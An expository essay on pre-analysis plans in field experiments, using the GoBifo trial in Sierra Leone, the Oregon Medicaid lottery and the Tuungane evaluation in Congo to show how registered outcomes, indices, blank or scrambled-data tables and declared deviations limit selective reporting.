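| Village had used the tarpaulin | 90 | −8 | 4 | 4 |
| Village could show the tarpaulin to researchers | 84 | −12 | 5 | 5 |
| Would like to join the village committee | 36 | −4 | 2 | 10 |
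| Voted in the 2008 local election | 85 | −4 | 2 | 10 |

In this story, villagers grew tired of meetings after years of compulsory participation. They stayed away from the tarpaulin meeting, and a smaller group made the decision. The village then used its tarpaulin less or lost track of it. Eventually people lost interest in serving on the committee and even in voting.

It sounds plausible because each row seems to cause the next. But the election took place the year before the tarpaulins arrived. Four of the six rows also concern the same tarpaulin, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. The first three rows are significant only at the looser 10% level.

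The next seven rows support the opposite claim, that GoBifo strengthened institutions:

| Outcome | Control villages (%) | Effect of GoBifo (points) | Standard error | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community teachers have had training | 47 | +12 | 7 | 4 |
| Belongs to a women's group | 24 | +6 | 2 | 8 |
| Someone took minutes at the last village meeting | 30 | +14 | 6 | 5 |
| Village keeps building materials in a public place | 13 | +25 | 10 | 5 |
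| A chiefdom official did not have the most influence over the tarpaulin | 54 | +6 | 3 | 6 |
| Agrees that responsible young people can be good leaders | 76 | +4 | 2 | 6, 12 |
| Can name the year of the next general election | 19 | +4 | 2 | 9 |

The second table can be read as evidence of learning by doing. On this reading, villagers who had run a GoBifo project went on to organise other things, such as teacher training and women's groups. They kept minutes and stored materials where everyone could see them. The chiefs' control weakened, young leaders became more acceptable, and people took more interest in national politics. This selection is harder to fault than the first, since it draws on six hypotheses and every row except the top one is significant at the 5% level. However, the largest effect comes from only 84 villages.

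All 13 estimates are genuine, and with this many outcomes some were bound to look impressive by chance. But both stories leave out rows that weaken them. The meeting fatigue story leaves out that slightly more adults came to the salt-or-batteries meeting in GoBifo villages than in control villages, and that about as many households benefited from the tarpaulin. Traditional chiefs and elders chaired 52% of the village committees in both groups, and the researchers found no rise in young people's share of committee seats, which is evidence against learning by doing.

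The full results support neither interpretation. Of 62 outcomes on collective action, GoBifo significantly improved three and worsened four. Of 82 outcomes on inclusion, it improved four and worsened three. Casey and colleagues call the two interpretations "equally erroneous".

Even careful authors can lose track of rows in a set this large. Casey and colleagues write that only one of 21 outcomes on access to information, a visit from a ward committee member, was significant, but their table also marks the election-year row as significant.

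### One index instead of many rows

The plan removed the choice of row by combining the outcomes under each hypothesis into an index. The researchers first turned every outcome so that a higher number meant a better result, which for fights means counting fewer as better. They then converted each outcome *y* into a score:

*z* = (*y* − control mean) / control standard deviation

Where a score was missing, they filled in the average for that village's group, GoBifo or control. A village's index is the plain average of its *K* scores, (*z*₁ + … + *z*ₖ)/*K*, and the effect is the difference in the index between GoBifo and control villages, adjusted for ward, village size and distance to a road. In an invented example, 40% of people in the average control village belong to a savings group, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A village at 50% scores +0.5. If it scores −0.5 on meeting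 attendance, its index over the two outcomes is zero.

A researcher who likes the result on minute-taking must therefore also count the result on missing tarpaulins. Inclusion outcomes fill three rows of the first table and two of the second, yet the inclusion index is 0.002. Averaging also cuts the number of main tests from 334 to 12, which under a Bonferroni adjustment would raise the significance threshold for each test from 0.00015 to 0.0042. But a researcher who could move outcomes between indices after seeing the results could still shape the table, so the grouping has to be fixed beforehand.

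The weights given to outcomes must also be fixed before measurement. As a check, Casey and colleagues gave less weight to overlapping outcomes. The effect on participation in governance rose from 0.090 to 0.160 and was significant after a Bonferroni adjustment for 12 tests.

Olken points out that it is hard to tell which outcomes are driving a change in an index, and that policymakers may not know what to do with one. The index for local public services, for example, shows a solid gain even though one of its outcomes fell sharply. Among control villages, 29% had taken a proposal to a charity or donor, and GoBifo cut that share by 15 percentage points, perhaps because its grants replaced other fundraising. Readers can see this drop only because the researchers also published every outcome separately.

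Equal weights can also let trivial outcomes hide an important result. Glennerster (2013), in *Pre-analysis plans at Berkeley's BITSS conference*, describes a later trial of programmes for adolescent girls in Bangladesh. Years of schooling and scores in maths and literacy improved strongly, but the education index also included items such as how often a girl read a magazine, which didn't improve and lowered the average. The team hoped readers would let it depart from the plan and focus on the more important outcomes. The request is reasonable, but it brings back the choice of row that the index was meant to remove. For their next trial, Glennerster and two colleagues named primary and secondary outcomes in the plan.

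Something similar may have happened with GoBifo. In *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries*, Anderson and Magruder (2017) reanalysed the data with a method that lets researchers search one part of a dataset freely and then test what they found on the rest. In *Highly Powered Analysis Plans* (2022), they used an index that gives more weight to outcomes with larger effects, with the weights calculated from the data by a rule written in advance. Both times they found some positive effects on institutions and concluded that their method would have changed the trial's conclusions. But they already knew the published results, so this evidence is exploratory for GoBifo.

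A registered follow-up, *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023), is more persuasive. It returned to all 236 villages in 2016. The combined effect on infrastructure and the economy was still 0.204, about two-thirds of its earlier size. The effect on institutions was small but significant, at 0.059 in the paper's text and 0.066 in its table. Both figures fall inside the 2009 confidence interval, so the original trial could easily have missed an effect of that size. The effect may also have developed later, since 60 of the GoBifo villages received further grants from 2010. The "strengthened" conclusion was therefore probably less wrong than the "weakened" one, but the seven rows behind it were not enough to show that.

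### What the researchers dropped and added

Casey and colleagues dropped two survey questions after the baseline, one about how much local tax the authorities collected and one about how the chiefdom and the elected local government divided it. Fewer than 1% of respondents knew the answers. The researchers explain the decision in their paper and concede that it might have been better to write a rule in 2005 stating how little variation would disqualify an outcome.

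They also write that they dropped nothing from the 2009 plan, which is almost true. A note under one table lists five planned outcomes they left out because too few villages had data: whether the village had football equipment, and financial contributions to four kinds of facility, such as markets and grain stores. Nothing suggests that the results influenced these omissions, but a reader who skipped the note would miss them. The researchers kept some useless rows, including whether the village met to discuss the tarpaulin, which 98% of control villages did.

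The additions matter more. The 2009 plan had 11 hypotheses, including one on attitudes that had been added since 2005. While writing the paper, the researchers added a twelfth row, project implementation, using outcomes already in the plan. They also grouped the hypotheses into two families, one for infrastructure and the economy and one for institutions. They disclosed both changes and published p values adjusted for 11 hypotheses as well as for 12.

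As a stricter check, they also reran the analysis with only the 2005 hypotheses and the outcomes in the baseline survey. They describe the main results as unchanged, which slightly overstates the similarity. In that version, collective action (0.134) and information about governance (0.097) were each significant before adjustment, although neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni adjustment for the eight institutional hypotheses.

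### The World Bank's more positive study

The World Bank, which funded GoBifo, carried out its own study of the programme at the same time. Miguel writes in a teaching page, *A pre-analysis plan example*, that this study was qualitative and unregistered, and that it found much more positive effects. Miguel adds that it is difficult to tell whether selective reporting was involved.

The difference could have innocent explanations. A qualitative study can pick up changes that a survey misses, and villagers with a new latrine and a bank account had good reason to speak well of the programme. The Bank also helped pay for the registered trial, so its money alone can't explain the difference. Miguel is also comparing a rival study with his own.

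## Oregon: a published plan with the effect columns left blank

The GoBifo researchers fixed their hypotheses and outcomes in advance. A team studying health insurance in Oregon also published its blank results tables.

In 2008 Oregon had about 10,000 open places in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Almost 90,000 people signed up. Between March and September the state drew about 30,000 of them by lottery, and the winners could apply for themselves and their households. To qualify, they needed an income below the poverty line and six months without insurance. The state chose a lottery because it seemed the fairest way to allocate the limited places, and the draw also created a randomised trial, with the losers as its control group.

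The researchers began interviewing people in person in the Portland area in September 2009. The interviewers weighed them, took their blood pressure and a few drops of blood, listed their medicines and asked about their health, mood and finances. The analysis covers 12,229 people (6,387 lottery winners and 5,842 controls), interviewed on average 25 months after the lottery began.

### The blank tables

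*The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2012), a plan dated 16 April 2012, lays out ten results tables for these interviews. One table has 15 rows of physical measurements, with three groups of people side by side. The extract below keeps four of the rows and stacks the groups instead.

| Measure | Group | Control mean (%) | Effect of lottery | Effect of insurance | P value |
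|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obese | Everyone | 41.5 | | | |
| | High-risk | 55.8 | | | |
| | Aged 50–64 | 44.8 | | | |
| High blood pressure | Everyone | 16.3 | | | |
| | High-risk | 29.3 | | | |
| | Aged 50–64 | 28.3 | | | |
| High total cholesterol | Everyone | 10.2 | | | |
| | High-risk | 13.0 | | | |
| | Aged 50–64 | 13.9 | | | |
| Blood sugar in the diabetic range | Everyone | 8.0 | | | |
| | High-risk | 21.8 | | | |
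| | Aged 50–64 | 14.7 | | | |

*The high-risk group (3,314 people) reported a diagnosis of diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol, a heart attack or heart failure from before the lottery. The group aged 50–64 has 3,372 people.*

The two effect columns answer different questions. The effect of the lottery is the difference between everyone who won and everyone who lost, whether or not they ended up insured. Many winners never applied or turned out not to qualify, and some losers got Medicaid by another route. By the time of the interviews, 18.4% of the control group had been on Medicaid at some point, and winning raised that share by 24.1 percentage points. The effect of insurance scales the first effect up to allow for this:

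effect of insurance = effect of lottery / 0.241

If the rate of high blood pressure were 1 percentage point lower among winners than losers, the estimated effect of having Medicaid would be a fall of about 4 points. The calculation assumes that winning changed people's health only by getting them insured. Baicker and colleagues checked for other routes and found that winners were 2.3 points more likely to receive food stamps, a difference they judged too small to matter.

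### Why the control column could be filled

An effect is a difference between two groups, so one group's figures can't show it. The team could learn that 30% of the control group screened positive for depression and still not know whether the winners did better.

Those figures help researchers choose rows by showing which outcomes are too rare to study and which hardly vary, a problem the GoBifo team had with its questions about local tax. They also help researchers decide what to adjust for. Adjusting for age, for example, can make an estimate more precise, but trying out adjustments on the full data invites p-hacking, so Baicker and colleagues tried them on the control group alone. Age and sex explained a considerable part of the variation only for blood pressure, so they adjusted only those rows for age and sex. The team in Congo rehearsed its analysis in a similar way, using scrambled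 data.

Looking at the control group can still reveal a little about the eventual results. Suppose that, by chance, its members were 2 points more depressed than the waiting list as a whole. Comparing them with the winners would then tend to overstate the benefit of winning the lottery by 2 points, and the benefit of insurance by about 8. A team with an earlier survey of the same people might notice the difference and give depression a prominent row. Nothing suggests that this happened in Oregon, but researchers who use control data should disclose it, as this team did.

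Drawing the tables didn't remove every ambiguity. The plan's text lists getting all needed treatment for substance abuse among the measures of access to care, but the blank table has no row for it.

### What the team knew and what it left open

When the team wrote the plan, they already knew some of the lottery's effects from a postal survey and official records from about a year after the draw. According to *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, a page from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, winners used more health care, had less medical debt and reported better physical and mental health. The researchers copied many rows from that earlier study, so they had good reason to expect favourable results on use of care, finances and mood. The rows for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar were new, so they are a better test of the method.

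The team had also finished collecting the data 16 months before it dated the plan. It said it aimed to fix the analysis before comparing outcomes between the groups. In *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, a later plan for a study of employment, Baicker, Finkelstein and colleagues (2013) said explicitly that they had not examined the winners' outcomes. This assurance is clearer, but readers have to take both on trust.

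The plan's date is hard to confirm. The paper came out on 2 May 2013 and cited a copy of the plan on the NBER website. The American Economic Association's trial registry (AEA RCT Registry, 2013) gives 17 July 2013 as the date of first registration, and its change log shows that the plan was added in the version of 7 August. The log includes a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, but this can only show whether the plan has changed since that August. The best evidence that the plan is genuine may be its control column, which doesn't quite match the published one. Anyone forging a plan after the fact would probably have copied the final figures.

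Baicker and colleagues planned to explore an outcome further, for example by sex, race, education or smoking, only if its main estimate was large or statistically significant. This is a sensible way to save effort, and they announced it, but it means they would look for exceptions to the notable results and not to the null ones. They also left some measures for later plans, including pulse, waist size, a blood marker of inflammation, and the care of asthma and diabetes.

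Several of the rows held back were eventually reported, after a long wait, though rows held back can go unreported without readers noticing. Allen, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019) wrote a separate plan for chronic conditions and further physical measures in *The Effect of Medicaid on Chronic Conditions Care and Physical Health Outcomes*. According to NBER, the team reported in 2021 no effect on pulse, obesity or markers of inflammation.

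### From the plan to the published paper

The results appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine as Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013), in *The Oregon Experiment*, reported them a year after the plan. These are the main physical rows, the depression row and two of the rows that the authors added:

| Outcome | Control mean | Effect of insurance (95% confidence interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
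| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 119.3 | −0.52 (−2.97 to 1.93) | 0.68 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 76.0 | −0.81 (−2.65 to 1.04) | 0.39 |
| High blood pressure (%) | 16.3 | −1.33 (−7.16 to 4.49) | 0.65 |
| Total cholesterol (mg/dl) | 204.1 | 2.20 (−3.44 to 7.84) | 0.45 |
| High total cholesterol (%) | 14.1 | −2.43 (−7.75 to 2.89) | 0.37 |
| HDL ("good") cholesterol (mg/dl) | 47.6 | 0.83 (−1.31 to 2.98) | 0.45 |
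| Low HDL cholesterol (%) | 28.0 | −2.82 (−10.28 to 4.64) | 0.46 |
| Glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar (%) | 5.3 | 0.01 (−0.09 to 0.11) | 0.82 |
| Glycated haemoglobin in the diabetic range (%) | 5.1 | −0.93 (−4.44 to 2.59) | 0.61 |
| Predicted 10-year risk of heart disease or stroke (%) | 8.2 | −0.21 (−1.56 to 1.15) | 0.76 |
| Positive screen for depression (%) | 30.0 | −9.15 (−16.70 to −1.60) | 0.02 |
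| *Added:* diabetes diagnosis after the lottery (%) | 1.1 | 3.83 (1.93 to 5.73) | <0.001 |
| *Added:* takes diabetes medication (%) | 6.4 | 5.43 (1.39 to 9.48) | 0.008 |

*Effects on percentages are in percentage points.*

The rows on physical health disappointed anyone who hoped that Medicaid would quickly improve people's health, but they stayed in the main table with the good news on depression. The authors also put the null results first in the abstract. *The Impact of Medicaid on Clinical Outcomes* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013), a summary for the press and public, repeated them and added that the higher-risk groups showed no significant effects either. The United States was about to expand Medicaid, and some of the authors had ties that might have led them to welcome a better result. Jonathan Gruber had been a paid consultant to the Obama administration while it developed the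 law behind the expansion, and Joseph Newhouse was a director of an insurer that sold Medicaid policies.

The rest of the plan survived less neatly:

| In the 2012 plan | In the 2013 article | How the authors marked it |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rows for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar | Filled in the main clinical table | No change to mark |
| Five rows for body mass index, being overweight, and milder cut-offs for the other measures | Not in the article's own tables | Not marked |
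| Obesity, among the physical measures | Moved to a table on use of health care | Not marked |
| Physical measures for two subgroups | Described in the text, with figures in a supplementary appendix; only the predicted risk stayed in the main table | Stated in the text |
| Depression screen, among self-reported measures | Moved to the main clinical table | Not marked |
| Eight rows for undiagnosed and unmedicated conditions | Main table has eight rows for new diagnoses and current medication instead | Footnote: not prespecified |
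| Seven rows for preventive care and five for finances | All filled | No change to mark |
| Column for the effect of the lottery | Not in the outcome tables, which give the effect of insurance with a confidence interval | Not marked |

The article has a long supplementary appendix, so a row's absence from the main tables doesn't mean that the team suppressed it. Moving the depression row put a questionnaire result among blood tests, where it looks more clinical, but it also meant that readers would see the nine null rows above it. The move had a precedent in the plan, which had already grouped depression with high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes in its table of undiagnosed conditions.

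The added rows deserve more suspicion. The authors wrote that "virtually all" their analyses were prespecified, which overstates the case for the main clinical table, where 8 of 21 rows carry the footnote marking them as additions. Three of those eight are significant: diabetes diagnosis, diabetes medication and depression diagnosis. A reader of the table can discount them, but the abstract and the public summary both report the diabetes results without marking them as additions, and the summary lists them first under physical health. The diagnosis result survives a Bonferroni adjustment for eight rows, which lowers the threshold to 0.00625, but the medication result narrowly fails.

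The depression result is less secure than its prominence suggests. The fall of 9.15 points comes from a difference of about 2.2 points between lottery winners and losers, and its exact p value of 0.018 would not be significant after a Bonferroni adjustment for just the four conditions in the table. But the first-year study had already found better mental health using a different kind of survey, which makes a fluke less likely.

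Some control means also changed without explanation. Between the plan and the article, the share of the control group with low HDL cholesterol rose from 18.4% to 28.0%, and the share with blood sugar in the diabetic range fell from 8.0% to 5.1%. The blood pressure and obesity figures stayed the same. Since only the blood test figures changed among these measures, the most likely cause is a new formula for converting dried blood spot results into standard units. A new formula would be unlikely to create or hide an effect if it were applied to both groups, but it would change who counts as diabetic, and a one-line note would have explained the change. The average number of visits to a doctor's office also fell, from 6.7 to 5.5 a year, and its spread nearly halved, which suggests that some extreme answers were removed.

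The article defines high blood pressure as a systolic reading of at least 140 *and* a diastolic reading of at least 90, while the plan uses *or*. The control mean is 16.3% in both documents, so the difference is probably a wording error. Outsiders can check such discrepancies because NBER offers the public data and the article's code.

### The dispute over statistical power

A study's power is its chance of finding a significant effect when an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The Oregon study had a large sample, but the lottery changed the insurance of only about a quarter of the winners, which diluted every difference between winners and losers. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap in coverage between the two groups, so a gap of 24.1 percentage points requires about 17 times as many people as a gap of 100.

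The plan's own figures show how little the high blood pressure row could detect. After allowing for survey weights, the team had the equivalent of 5,406 winners and 4,786 controls. With 16.3% of controls affected, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.163 × 0.837 × (1/5,406 + 1/4,786)) = 0.0073

or 0.73 percentage points. Dividing by 0.241 gives about 3 points for the effect of insurance. For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8.5 points, so Medicaid would have had to cut high blood pressure roughly in half. Baicker and colleagues had all these numbers in April 2012. One more column in the blank table, giving the smallest effect each row could reliably detect, would have warned readers before anyone knew the results.

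The argument started after publication instead. In *More Medicaid study power calculations (our rejected NEJM letter)*, Richardson, Aaron and Austin simulated the experiment 10,000 times and found only 39.3% power to detect a 30% cut in high blood pressure. They estimated that 80% power would have taken 36,100 participants. Mother Jones' *Followup* argued more simply to the public that the best estimates mostly favoured Medicaid, so it had probably improved people's health. Seven of the nine physical health rows do favour Medicaid, though they overlap.

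The journal turned down the critics' letter and printed others. Austin, Aaron and Richardson quote one from Ross Boylan in *NEJM letters on the Oregon Medicaid study*. Boylan called the abstract misleading because many readers had taken "no significant improvements" to mean no improvements. He was right about the misreading, although the Oregon researchers had written in the article that their intervals were wide enough to include clinically important changes.

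Baicker sensibly argued that readers should judge power from the confidence intervals. In a message printed in The Incidental Economist's *What about power for the blood pressure result?*, Baicker noted that the results rule out a fall in diastolic pressure of more than 2.65 mm Hg. An earlier insurance experiment by the research organisation RAND had found a fall of 3 among poorer participants, and studies of Californians who lost Medicaid had found changes of 6 to 9. The same blog post put the power to detect a 3-point cut in high blood pressure at 85%, but the published interval implies a figure closer to 17%.

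The comparison with earlier studies is weaker. Austin and colleagues replied that the California patients all had high blood pressure, while at most 16% of the Oregon sample did. If treatment lowers diastolic pressure by 5 mm Hg in 16% of people, the average falls by 0.8 mm Hg, which is almost exactly the published estimate and far too small for the study to confirm. They added that nobody had reported results for people with high blood pressure at the time of the lottery. That is true of measured blood pressure, because the team had no readings from before the draw. But the plan included a separate analysis of people who already had a diagnosis, and for them Baicker and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than 3.2 mm Hg. The study is therefore evidence against effects as large as California's, but it provides little evidence about moderate ones.

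The researchers had expected to have too little statistical power, so they planned the two subgroups and the combined score for predicted risk. The score helped most, letting them rule out a fall in predicted risk of more than about 20% for the whole sample and more than 10% for the high-risk group. A smaller fall could still matter to patients.

Blood sugar was the least informative row. Earlier trials had found that diabetes pills lower glycated haemoglobin by about 1 percentage point. Medicaid raised the share of people on diabetes medication by 5.4 percentage points, so the average should have fallen by about 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.11, so the pills may have worked as well as in the trials or not at all.

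## Congo: a full set of tables filled with scrambled data

The Oregon team left its effect columns empty, but a team in the Democratic Republic of Congo published tables with every column filled in using scrambled data, which made the effects meaningless. The researchers wanted to settle more than the row names, because two people can fill the same row with quite different numbers.

### Choices inside a single row

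Humphreys and colleagues used simulations to measure how much freedom a researcher still has after naming the cause and the outcome. They drew both variables at random, so that neither affected the other, and had a simulated researcher search for a significant result by varying one kind of choice at a time. A single planned test would give a false finding 5% of the time.

| What the researcher may choose afterwards | Observations | Chance of a false finding |
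|---|---|---|
| One covariate out of 1,000 | 200 | 12% |
| Any combination of 16 covariates | 25 | 56% |
| Any combination of 16 covariates | 100 | 15% |
| One of ten arbitrary ways to split the sample in two | 200 | 40% |
| Where to cut a graded outcome into "high" and "low" | 200 | 62% |

A covariate is a background variable, such as age, that an analysis adjusts for. With 16 covariates there are 2^16, or 65,536, combinations to try, but the risk of a misleading result from choosing among them shrinks as the sample grows. More data hardly helps with subgroups. Choosing among ten ways of splitting the sample misleads about as often as choosing among ten unrelated outcomes, which is about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). More data makes the problem worse for cut-offs, because each new observation adds another place to cut. A tester who grades an AI model's answers from 1 to 10 and picks the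 pass mark after seeing the grades has a milder version of this freedom. For yes-or-no variables, switching between three standard statistical models (linear, logit and probit) gave no extra scope for fishing.

Most real researchers are less shameless than the imaginary one, and a referee would probably query a strange cut-off, but splits by sex, age or region look respectable. Olken found subgroup analyses in 13 of 18 field experiments that five leading economics journals published in 2013 and the first half of 2014, and none of the 18 seemed to have an analysis plan. Registration on the medical model wouldn't require one either, because the World Health Organization's minimum list for trial registries includes the outcomes but not the method of analysis.

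### The mock report

The Congo team was evaluating Tuungane ("let's join together" in Swahili), an aid programme much like GoBifo. According to Humphreys, Sanchez de la Sierra and van der Windt (2014), in *Social and economic impacts of Tuungane*, it began in 2007 and worked in 1,250 war-affected villages with about 1.78 million people. It organised elections for village committees, trained villagers in leadership and good governance, and paid for local projects. Public lotteries decided which communities took part. The researchers worked with two aid organisations, the International Rescue Committee (IRC) and CARE International.

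The researchers also designed their own test. They set out to give $1,000 to each of 560 villages, half of them in Tuungane, to spend more or less as the village liked. They recorded who made the decisions and sent auditors to trace the money.

The team had agreed on its hypotheses with its partners and donors before the programme started. In January 2011, about three months into data collection, the researchers linked each hypothesis to particular survey questions and wrote the code for the analysis. They ran the code on the real answers collected so far, after scrambling the column that recorded which villages had been in Tuungane. Scrambling keeps each row's overall average intact but turns the effect column into noise, because each group is now a random mix of villages from inside and outside the programme. The team showed this "mock report" to the IRC and CARE, agreed with them on what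 to report and what would count as success, and posted it online.

The team had to make many small decisions to write the tables. For the row on whether villages chose their projects democratically, they had to decide which procedures count. Elections do, but a lottery or a consensus might too, so they committed to printing the results with and without these other procedures. They chose the standard deviation of villagers' benefits from among several possible measures of inequality. They decided to report school attendance for girls and boys separately as well as together. Complaints about the $1,000 were harder to interpret, because villagers with honest leaders have less to complain about, so the team planned to adjust for the share of the money that had gone missing.

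The table below shows some of these rows beside the real results from the final report, *Social and Economic Impacts of Tuungane* (Humphreys, Sanchez de la Sierra and van der Windt, 2012).

| Row | Mock effect (standard error) | Observations | Final effect (standard error) | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose project by election (points) | −5 (9) | 124 | −0.7 (4.4) | 451 |
| Chose project by election, lottery or consensus (points) | 1 (8) | 124 | 1.9 (4.2) | 451 |
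| Days at school in two weeks, girls | 0.19 (1.10) | 75 | −0.21 (0.34) | 1,469 |
| Days at school in two weeks, boys | −0.62 (1.21) | 79 | −0.04 (0.35) | 1,607 |
| Complaints, allowing for missing money | −0.21 (0.90) | 62 | 0.68 (0.37) | 3,590 |

*The mock effects are noise by design. The two complaints figures come from different tests.*

The standard errors are the useful part of a scrambled table because they help researchers work out how small an effect the finished study could detect. Readers of the Oregon tables had to calculate this themselves. Olken suggests repeating the fake randomisation many times to work it out.

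Researchers disagree about which real data are safe to look at beforehand. Scrambled data still include the villages in the programme, and the spread of their answers can reveal something about the effect. For example, if every village gives the same answer, the effect must be zero. Humphreys and colleagues therefore came to prefer looking at only one group, such as the controls, as the Oregon team did. Olken often prefers the full scrambled set, because researchers have usually seen the overall averages already and could use the control average to work out the programme average. If half the villages are in the programme, the overall average is 35% and the control average is 30%, then the programme average must be 40%. The problem Olken raises is more serious, because it reveals the effect itself.

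### Flaws, and changes in the final report

The researchers disclosed several flaws. They thought of scrambling rather late, so the first drafts of a few tables used the true programme data. Those drafts covered between 2% and 15% of the data, from two of the four provinces. This probably did little harm, because if a programme has no effect, an estimate from a random 15% of the sample accounts for only 15% of the chance variation in the final estimate. The team also registered the study about three years after the deadline used in medicine, which is before the first participant enrols.

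Scrambling can't stop researchers from learning things in the field, either. Olken gives the example of evaluators who notice that children in a tutoring programme seem happy and add a measure of well-being to the plan. Two of the Congo researchers were in the country from June to December 2010, just before the team wrote its plan, though the hypotheses were already fixed by then.

The final report largely kept the tables. The researchers later published extracts from four of the mock tables, and all four appear in the final report under the same numbers. Most of the results are null, which can't have pleased the partners. A section on departures from the mock report announces three changes and then describes five:

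| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Two analyses added at the IRC's request, on male dominance and on attitudes to women | No significant effect in either |
| New test for complaints | Significant, unlike the original test |
| Health knowledge index limited to facts given to ordinary villagers | No substantive difference |
| Average effects added to several complex tables | Easier to summarise |
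| Summary table based on those averages | A significant row no longer counts if the average is insignificant |

Humphreys and colleagues write that the IRC made its requests without knowing the results. The complaints row is more troubling. Write *T* for being in Tuungane and *M* for the share of money missing:

complaints = *a* + *bT* + *cM* + *d*(*T* × *M*)

The mock report left out the last term and tested *b*, which shows whether Tuungane villagers complain more than others who have lost the same share of money. The new analysis tests *d*, which shows whether complaints rise more steeply in Tuungane villages as more money goes missing. The estimate of *d* is 0.68 (standard error 0.37). It passes the planned one-sided test, which can detect only benefits (*p* is about 0.03), but would narrowly fail the usual two-sided test (*p* is about 0.07).

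The new test is arguably closer to the idea of holding leaders to account, and the researchers say that the original found nothing. But both tests fit the same row label. If the team had published only a blank row called "willingness to complain when money is missing", no outsider could have noticed the switch. The result held in six of seven robustness checks, but those varied choices such as the weighting and clustering of villages, and none went back to the original test. The report's conclusions present the finding as a sign of "bottom up accountability" without repeating the caveat. The abstract of the 2014 edition leaves it out.

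The new averages made the programme look less effective. Tuungane raised the share of women on the committees that managed the $1,000 by 3 percentage points from 16%, a statistically significant increase. But the average for that table also counts more men and a larger committee as improvements, so a fall in the number of men offset part of the gain, and the effect on the average was not significant. The GoBifo index for public services similarly hid a result.

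The Congo team made a sixth change, not on the list, by adding a column for adverse effects to the summary table. The mock report's version of the table used one-sided tests and could not show harm. Olken warns that anyone who commits to such a test must treat even a terrible result as no effect. Households in Tuungane areas reported $3.09 less income over two weeks than the control average of $22.77, a significant difference on a two-sided test. Under the original plan, the summary would have shown only a lack of benefit.

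The detailed tables also show a mistake in the text. According to the text, Tuungane led to a significant 6% fall in the share of villages where committee members reported no independent oversight of the money. The table gives falls of 5.15 and 3.9 points from two sets of interviews, and neither is significant.

### The case against planning everything

Humphreys and colleagues describe a stricter scheme, in which researchers write two complete articles, one for a positive result and one for a negative result, and seal them in envelopes until the data arrive. That could work for one simple hypothesis, but not for 15, which have 14 million possible patterns of results. The Congo team found it very hard to write a sensible discussion of even one random set of findings.

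Olken raises a related problem with analyses that depend on one another. Suppose a paper has one main table and ten follow-up tables, each result can be positive, zero or negative, and each question depends on the answers before it. Olken puts the number of regressions to plan at 3^10, or 59,049. That counts only the possible versions of the last table, and the total for all eleven tables is 88,573.

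The number is less daunting than it looks, because researchers can commit to running all ten follow-ups whatever the main result, which takes 11 tables. Olken replies that many early plans in economics tried to cover everything and ran to more than 50 pages, and that the resulting papers can fill up with results nobody needs. That is a fair complaint about a journal article, but the extra results can go in an appendix. In a table of benchmark scores, no row depends on another, so there is no tree.

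A more serious drawback is that researchers can miss what they didn't plan to look for. In a study of scholarships in Kenya, lightning struck a school, some local people blamed the charity running the programme, and several schools withdrew. Leaving those schools out of some analyses was reasonable, but nobody would have written a rule for this in advance. The Congo team faced a similar problem when political tensions before an election led to the expulsion of its staff from Maniema province, and it lost 89% of the villages there for the last round of surveys. Olken also repeats William Easterly's joke that Columbus's evaluators would have found that sailing west had no effect on reaching the Indies and cut off the funding.

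In principle, researchers can label an unexpected result as exploratory and run a new trial to confirm it. Olken doubts that economists can afford the second trial. The US National Science Foundation's 2014 budget for social and economic sciences was $102 million, compared with about $30 billion for the National Institutes of Health. If the second trial never happens, the exploratory result is the only evidence anyone will get, and that knowledge is lost if journals refuse to print it. Olken therefore favours a short plan that specifies one or a few primary outcomes, the statistical model and the covariates, especially when a partner has a stake in the answer.

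### Detailed but not binding

Humphreys and colleagues accept most of these drawbacks but still want the full detail, so they propose making the plan non-binding. Researchers would register complete mock tables or code with a third party. They could depart from these for a good reason, but would mark every departure and, where possible, report both the planned and the revised results. Journals would recognise registered work without rejecting papers that deviate. In *Fisheries Management*, a comment published alongside the proposal, Laitin (2013) agreed that fishing was a serious flaw in political science and called the proposal worthy of consideration.

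The team supports the idea with a simple model, which assumes that half of all tested claims are true. A planned test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. An honest improvement to the plan raises detection to 90% without raising the false alarm rate. A fisher who gets a null result tries other analyses and finds a positive one 50% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. The table applies these figures to 1,000 invented studies. Fishers run 200 of them, and honest researchers run the other 800 and improve the plan in half of those.

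| Rule | Positive results | False positives | Share false | Real effects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding plans | 425 | 25 | 6% | 100 |
| No registration | 493 | 63 | 13% | 70 |
| Non-binding, kept to the plan | 255 | 15 | 6% | 50 |
| Non-binding, declared a change | 238 | 48 | 20% | 20 |

Binding plans prevent fishing but miss 30 more real effects. Under the non-binding rule, a positive result from a study that kept to its plan is as trustworthy as one under a binding rule, and readers know to be more careful with results from other studies. The model assumes that everyone declares their changes and that the rule doesn't alter how researchers behave.

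In the World Bank's *Preregistration of studies to avoid fishing and allow transparent discovery*, Berk Özler, an economist at the bank, describes being partway through a paper with a registered plan and already knowing that some changes would improve it. The paper would label which results followed the plan, which deviated from it, and which were never in it. But one hard-line referee could still recommend rejection over any deviation, even one openly disclosed. Özler worried that researchers who fear this may stick with a worse method or avoid the question altogether.

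### What audits of plans have found

Miguel (2021), in *Evidence on Research Transparency in Economics*, reviews two studies by the political scientists Ofosu and Posner that provide some evidence on these fears. Miguel was one of the GoBifo researchers and advocates plans, but also reports the unfavourable findings.

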